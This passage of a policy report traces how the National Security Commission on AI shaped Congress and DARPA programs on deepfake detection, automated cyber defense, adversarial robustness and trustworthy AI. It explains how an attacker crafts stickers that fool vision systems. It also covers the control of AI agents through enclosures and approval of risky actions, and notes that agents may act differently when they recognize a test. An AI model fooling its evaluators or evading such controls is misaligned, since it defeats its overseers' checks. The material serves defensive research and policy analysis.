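The evidence that the Commission influenced Congress is strongest for policy measures. In the House committee, Langevin and Elise Stefanik won nearly a dozen amendments that Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Secure Several AI Commission Recommendations In HASC's FY '22 NDAA* described as direct recommendations from the Commission. Langevin said the same in a statement reproduced in Vote Smart's *Langevin Stefanik Amendments on Artificial Intelligence and National Security Clear Key Committee*. According to the Potomac Officers Club,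 a trade group, Senator Rob Portman also credited the Commission with the idea for a measure on shared libraries of Pentagon data that companies could use to develop AI.

Langevin and Stefanik had reason to exaggerate such links, since they had helped to create the Commission and its success reflected well on them, but the claim fits other evidence. Martijn Rasser of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, wrote in CNAS (2021) that many of the recommendations had become law, and section 247 could not have existed without the Commission. The House amendments that Defense Daily described covered subjects such as contracting methods and goals for AI readiness, so they show little about DARPA's research budget.

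The Future of Defense Task Force was also well placed to influence DARPA's budget. It had called for more DARPA funding in September 2020, six months before the Commission's final report, and its members sat on the committee that writes the House version of the NDAA. Like the Commission, it asked for the 3.4 percent share, a figure both groups took from the Defense Science Board. Congress was also increasing research budgets across the Pentagon that year, including for jet engines and biotechnology. The Commission's recommendations probably account for some of the $315 million, since Congress linked that money to them. How much they contributed to the rest of the increase is unknown.

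The case that the Commission influenced Congress is weakest for chips. Congress had authorized manufacturing incentives before the final report appeared, and by early 2021 carmakers were short of chips. That April, the Pentagon told appropriators that companies with plants in Taiwan, South Korea and China held nearly 90 percent of the world market for contract chipmaking. These were sufficient reasons to subsidize American factories, regardless of what the Commission recommended. Congress did not adopt the Commission's distinctive proposal to put $5 billion through DARPA.

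## What DARPA did

After March 2021, DARPA worked on manipulated media, cyber defense and the trustworthiness of AI, all subjects the Commission had made recommendations on. Its main programs on manipulated media and adversarial attacks were already running by then. DARPA gave reasons other than the Commission's report for its later cyber contest and its 2026 program on AI reliability.

### Manipulated media

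DARPA started Media Forensics in 2016 and followed it with Semantic Forensics (SemaFor) in 2020, according to DARPA's *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025). On March 2, 2021, the day after the Commission approved its final report, DARPA announced SemaFor's research teams. The report cannot have prompted the choice of teams, because one of the contracts, worth $4.85 million, dates from August 2020, according to SAM Daily (2024), a digest of federal contract notices.

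DARPA started its SemaFor program because forgers could often defeat detectors that look for statistical traces in a file, according to DARPA's *SemaFor*. The new tools would instead look for errors of meaning, such as the mismatched earrings that software might draw on a face if it had learned purely from data. In a news story about a protest, the tools might compare the buildings in a photograph with the stated location, and the article's account of the crowd's mood with the video.

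DARPA expected this method to favor the defender, since a forger has to get every detail right to escape a detector that needs to find only one or two mistakes. But a single inconsistency, such as mismatched earrings, does not prove forgery, because some people wear them. The advantage also shrinks as image generators make fewer such errors.

Four teams built the core algorithms, led by Kitware, Purdue University, UC Berkeley, and SRI International, where commissioner William Mark was an executive. They designed the software to detect fakes, determine whether an item came from its claimed source, and judge whether someone had made it with malicious intent. Lockheed Martin built a prototype that combined the resulting evidence for human analysts. Other teams, including Google and the chipmaker NVIDIA, studied what forgers might try next.

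Some researchers built models of particular people to detect fake videos of them. Kathleen Fisher, who ran DARPA's Information Innovation Office, described the technique in a podcast interview reported in The Cipher Brief's *DARPA's Focus on 'Manipulated Media' Lays Out Technology for Combatting Disinformation*. The software learns a speaker's small habits from genuine video, such as a lip that rises on a certain word, then checks whether the face in a suspicious video moves the same way. Fisher's example was Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, whom a fake video had shown calling on his country to surrender. The method works better for presidents than for private citizens because it needs enough genuine footage of the speaker.

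It is hard to judge how well the detectors worked. DARPA hired another company, PAR Government Systems, to run regular large-scale evaluations, but DARPA's public summary of SemaFor gives no accuracy figures. Even a high score would apply only to the kinds of fakes tested.

SemaFor ended in September 2024. The Commission had wanted $60–80 million a year for a period ending two years later. Before SemaFor ended, DARPA published a catalog of open-source tools and started a series of public contests in detecting AI-generated images. The Digital Safety Research Institute, a nonprofit product-testing group, took over the contests in March 2025. DARPA also hired Aptima to turn the research into commercial products, according to Biometric Update's *DARPA taps Aptima to bring media forensics to market amid deepfake surge*.

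DARPA appears to have done less in response to the Commission's request for provenance research. SemaFor's attribution software infers a video's source from its content, not from a publisher's signature or watermark. DARPA's descriptions of SemaFor mention no work on signatures or watermarks, and DARPA does not appear to have started a separate program on them.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA ran a contest in automated cyber defense, the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, before the Commission existed. According to DARPA, computers attacked and defended software without human help, and a system called Mayhem won. In August 2023 the agency announced a successor, the two-year AI Cyber Challenge.

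Fisher traced the new contest to a warning that Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, gave Congress in February 2023. Haines said that if China invaded Taiwan, it would very likely launch destructive cyberattacks on American civilian infrastructure. Much of that infrastructure depends on open-source software, and DARPA wanted to know whether AI could quickly fix the software's easier flaws.

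Contestants had to build systems that would find and repair flaws in real C and Java projects without human help, according to *SoK* (2026), a systematic study of the contest. The systems combined large language models with older methods of program analysis. For example, if a C program copied a file name into a 64-character space without checking its length, one tool might flag the missing check by reading the code. Another would run the program on thousands of unusual inputs until a long name made it crash, which would prove that the flaw was real. A language model could then write a patch that rejects long names, and the system would run the same input again to confirm that the program no longer crashed. It would also run the project's ordinary tests to check that the patch hadn't broken anything else.

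Seven teams won $2 million each in the semifinal of August 2024 and advanced to the final a year later. The organizers planted 70 flaws in software totaling 54 million lines. The systems also found 18 real flaws that the organizers had not planted. CyberScoop and DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* give these combined results for the seven teams:

| Type of flaw | Found | Patched |
|---|---|---|
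| Planted by the organizers (70) | 54 | 43 |
| Real, in C code | 6 | 0 |
| Real, in Java code | 12 | 11 |

The teams found 54 of the 70 planted flaws (77 percent) and patched 43 (61 percent), taking an average of 45 minutes per patch. DARPA's official results give higher rates of 86 and 68 percent, up from 37 and 25 percent in the semifinal. Those higher rates fit the same counts if there were 63 planted flaws instead of 70. Both sets of rates combine the results of all seven systems, so an organization that installed only one should expect to find fewer flaws.

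The results for real flaws were less even. The systems patched almost all of those they found in Java but none of the six they found in C, a language in which memory errors can give an attacker control of a machine. Six cases are too few to establish a general weakness, especially since the systems did patch planted flaws.

DARPA calculated an average cost of $152 for each successful task, such as a proven flaw or a working patch. It compared this with the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The $152 covers computing and language models, which together cost $359,000 in the final, but not the cost of building the systems. The semifinal prizes alone came to $14 million, almost 40 times the final's computing bill. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also each donated $350,000 in credits for their models, according to ARPA-H's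 *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. ARPA-H, the government's agency for high-risk health research, helped run the contest.

Team Atlanta won the $4 million first prize. The security company Trail of Bits (2025) came second with Buttercup, a system that wrote the contest's longest patch, at more than 300 lines. DARPA and other agencies then offered another $1.4 million to finalists that could show they had put their tools to use in critical infrastructure, according to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025). The offer gave teams a reason to seek users, but it is not evidence of how many they found.

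With the second prize of $3 million and the third of $1.5 million, the prizes total $23.9 million, or about $12 million a year, excluding the cost of running the contest. The Commission had asked for $20 million a year, but for AI that would watch networks for intruders and contain malware. DARPA's contestants instead removed flaws from software before an intruder could use them.

### Defenses against adversarial attacks

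DARPA invited proposals for its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) program in January 2019, two months before the commissioners began work. To explain why the program was needed, DARPA cited a stop sign that researchers had altered so that a self-driving car's software would read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Existing defenses typically worked against one known attack and failed against others. DARPA wanted defenses against broad classes of attack and a theory of why machine learning is vulnerable.

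Matt Turek, by then deputy director of the Information Innovation Office, described a military version of the problem, in which a sticker makes software classify a tank as a school bus. A vision system gives each possible label a score and selects the label with the highest one. An attacker who has a copy of the system can calculate how each dot of color on the sticker changes those scores, and adjust the pattern until "school bus" scores higher than "tank." To make the sticker work outdoors, the attacker repeats the process for many distances, angles and kinds of light.

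A defense needs at least two scores, one on ordinary pictures and one on pictures under attack. Suppose software recognizes the tank in 95 of 100 ordinary photographs, but in only 20 once the sticker is on it. With a defense, the figures become 90 and 70, so the software recognizes 50 more of the attacked photographs and five fewer of the ordinary ones. But an attacker who learns how the defense works can design a new sticker, and if that one cuts the 70 to 25, the defense has achieved very little. A fair test therefore has to include attacks aimed at the defense.

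GARD's researchers built a platform called Armory for repeating such tests under the same conditions. DARPA released it to the public in December 2021, along with an improved version of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defenses that began outside the program. The researchers also produced a set of photographs for testing defenses against physical stickers.

The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD's last year, FY2024. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), some of GARD's tools went to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the use of AI across the Pentagon. Turek called GARD's defenses state of the art, but that compares them with other defenses, many of which were weak. GARD's clearest achievement is its shared testing tools, which resemble what the Commission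 requested from the Pentagon's leadership in 2020, although DARPA had planned GARD before then.

### AI Forward and ANSR

In 2023 DARPA began AI Forward, an initiative on trustworthy AI that followed AI Next. DARPA held workshops to collect ideas, which it used to choose small research projects. One project, FACT, was to develop software that slows down a conversation between a person and a chatbot to point out hidden assumptions, because people tend to trust chatbots too much. Fisher was also worried about AI agents that can write and run code while connected to the internet, and wanted ways to keep them from causing serious harm.

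The White House requested $310 million for AI Forward in FY2025, more than three times the yearly amount the Commission had wanted for DARPA's two AI lines. The Commission had requested no specific sum for DARPA to spend on AI Forward's subject. However, DARPA's total request was about the same as the year before, so most of the $310 million must have come from other DARPA work or covered existing programs.

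Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) began in FY2023. Its researchers combine neural networks, which are good at recognizing things but hard to check, with rule-based programs, which are easier to check but handle messy input poorly. They hope the rules will make the whole system more predictable. ANSR's budget rose from $9.6 million in FY2023 to $19 million in FY2025, then fell to $4 million in the FY2026 request, according to Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025). The four years total about $47 million.

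### Why testing is not enough

ANSR also funded a study of how to justify relying on such systems. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that testing alone cannot justify very high confidence. In fields such as aviation, a critical system may have to fail less than once in a billion uses.

If a system fails with probability *p* each time, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs that chance to be no more than 5 percent, which takes about 3/*p* tests without a failure. That is about three million tests for a limit of one failure in a million uses, and three billion for one in a billion. The tests also have to match the conditions of real use.

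Engineers of conventional systems get around this by understanding the design almost completely and using tests to support that understanding. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for machine learning, because a network's behavior comes from its training examples and nobody can inspect its inner workings in enough detail. They recommend trusting the AI as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler components, called guards, that can override it.

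A self-driving car traveling at 20 meters per second that can brake at 5 meters per second squared needs 40 meters to stop. A short conventional program can calculate this distance and brake whenever an obstacle is closer, whatever the AI driver has decided, and engineers can check that program thoroughly. But the program also needs the obstacle's location, and it may need AI to get that from a camera image.

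Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this difficulty and suggest several layers of guards that perceive the world in different ways. If two systems each miss one obstacle in a thousand and their errors are independent, both will miss the same obstacle only once in a million. A designer cannot assume independence, however, because fog could blind both systems at once.

This argument is a reason to doubt that better testing alone could have delivered the Commission's "justified confidence." It also supports the Commission's advice to build safeguards around each AI component.

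### AIQ and SABER

DARPA launched AI Quantified (AIQ) in 2024 to look for mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can do. A model's score on 1,000 test problems is not enough to predict how it will do on the next 1,000, particularly if they are of a different kind. AIQ's researchers study when such results support a guarantee, first for a specific problem and then for whole classes of problems. They seek confidence in the AI component itself, whereas a guard is useful when that confidence is missing. The car example suggests that both are needed, since the guard's own perception has to be reliable.

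In March 2025 DARPA requested proposals for Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), whose first manager was Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian. SABER is meant to build a red team that attacks military AI systems under realistic conditions, so that the Pentagon can measure how vulnerable they are in the field. It comes closer than any other DARPA program to a specific request in the Commission's report. However, the Commission wanted permanent red teams serving the whole government, whereas a DARPA program lasts only a few years.

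ANSR, AIQ and SABER all began after March 2021, so the report could have influenced them. But DARPA had been working toward more reliable AI since AI Next, and SABER continues GARD's research on attacks. The Commission's only funding request that might have covered the three programs was its general target of $8 billion for defense AI.

### The AI Action Plan and AI Forge

In July 2025, more than four years after the Commission's report, the White House told DARPA in its AI Action Plan to lead a program on trustworthy AI, covering interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. DARPA would have help from the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST. The Commission had not specified who should lead this kind of research.

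The result is AI Forge, which DARPA announced in June 2026. *AI Forge* (2026), the agency's guide for applicants, argues that companies neglect the special problems of military AI because solving them brings no immediate commercial return. DARPA says it drew its list of 15 research challenges from the Action Plan, conversations with the plan's authors and a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies.

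DARPA wants interpretability researchers to identify which internal mechanisms cause a model's decision, since many current methods find only features that correlate with it. It also wants secure enclosures to control AI agents. Checking every action before an agent takes it would be too slow, so a system might require approval only for the riskiest actions and check the others afterward. DARPA also wants tests that predict how an agent will perform in real use. An agent may behave differently once it recognizes a test, which adds to the difficulties that Bloomfield and Rushby describe.

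Another challenge concerns "AI provenance," which here means a record of the data, code and updates that went into an AI system. AI provenance uses some of the same techniques as media provenance, such as cryptographic signatures, but does not address the origin of videos or photographs.

AI Forge pays university teams for projects of up to a year. DARPA first suggested budgets of $750,000 to $3 million, and the limit in the first round was $1.5 million. Researchers can get access to advanced commercial models and computing power, and DARPA expects them to release their work under open-source licenses. DARPA's initial call drew nearly 130 responses.

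Applications for the first round have closed, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, a page on the program's website. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the same site, lists 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. The winning teams have 12 months for their research, so the first full projects cannot finish before mid-2027. For its second round, DARPA added AI assurance as a fourth area. One new challenge is to find out how the military can justify continued trust in an AI system as conditions change.
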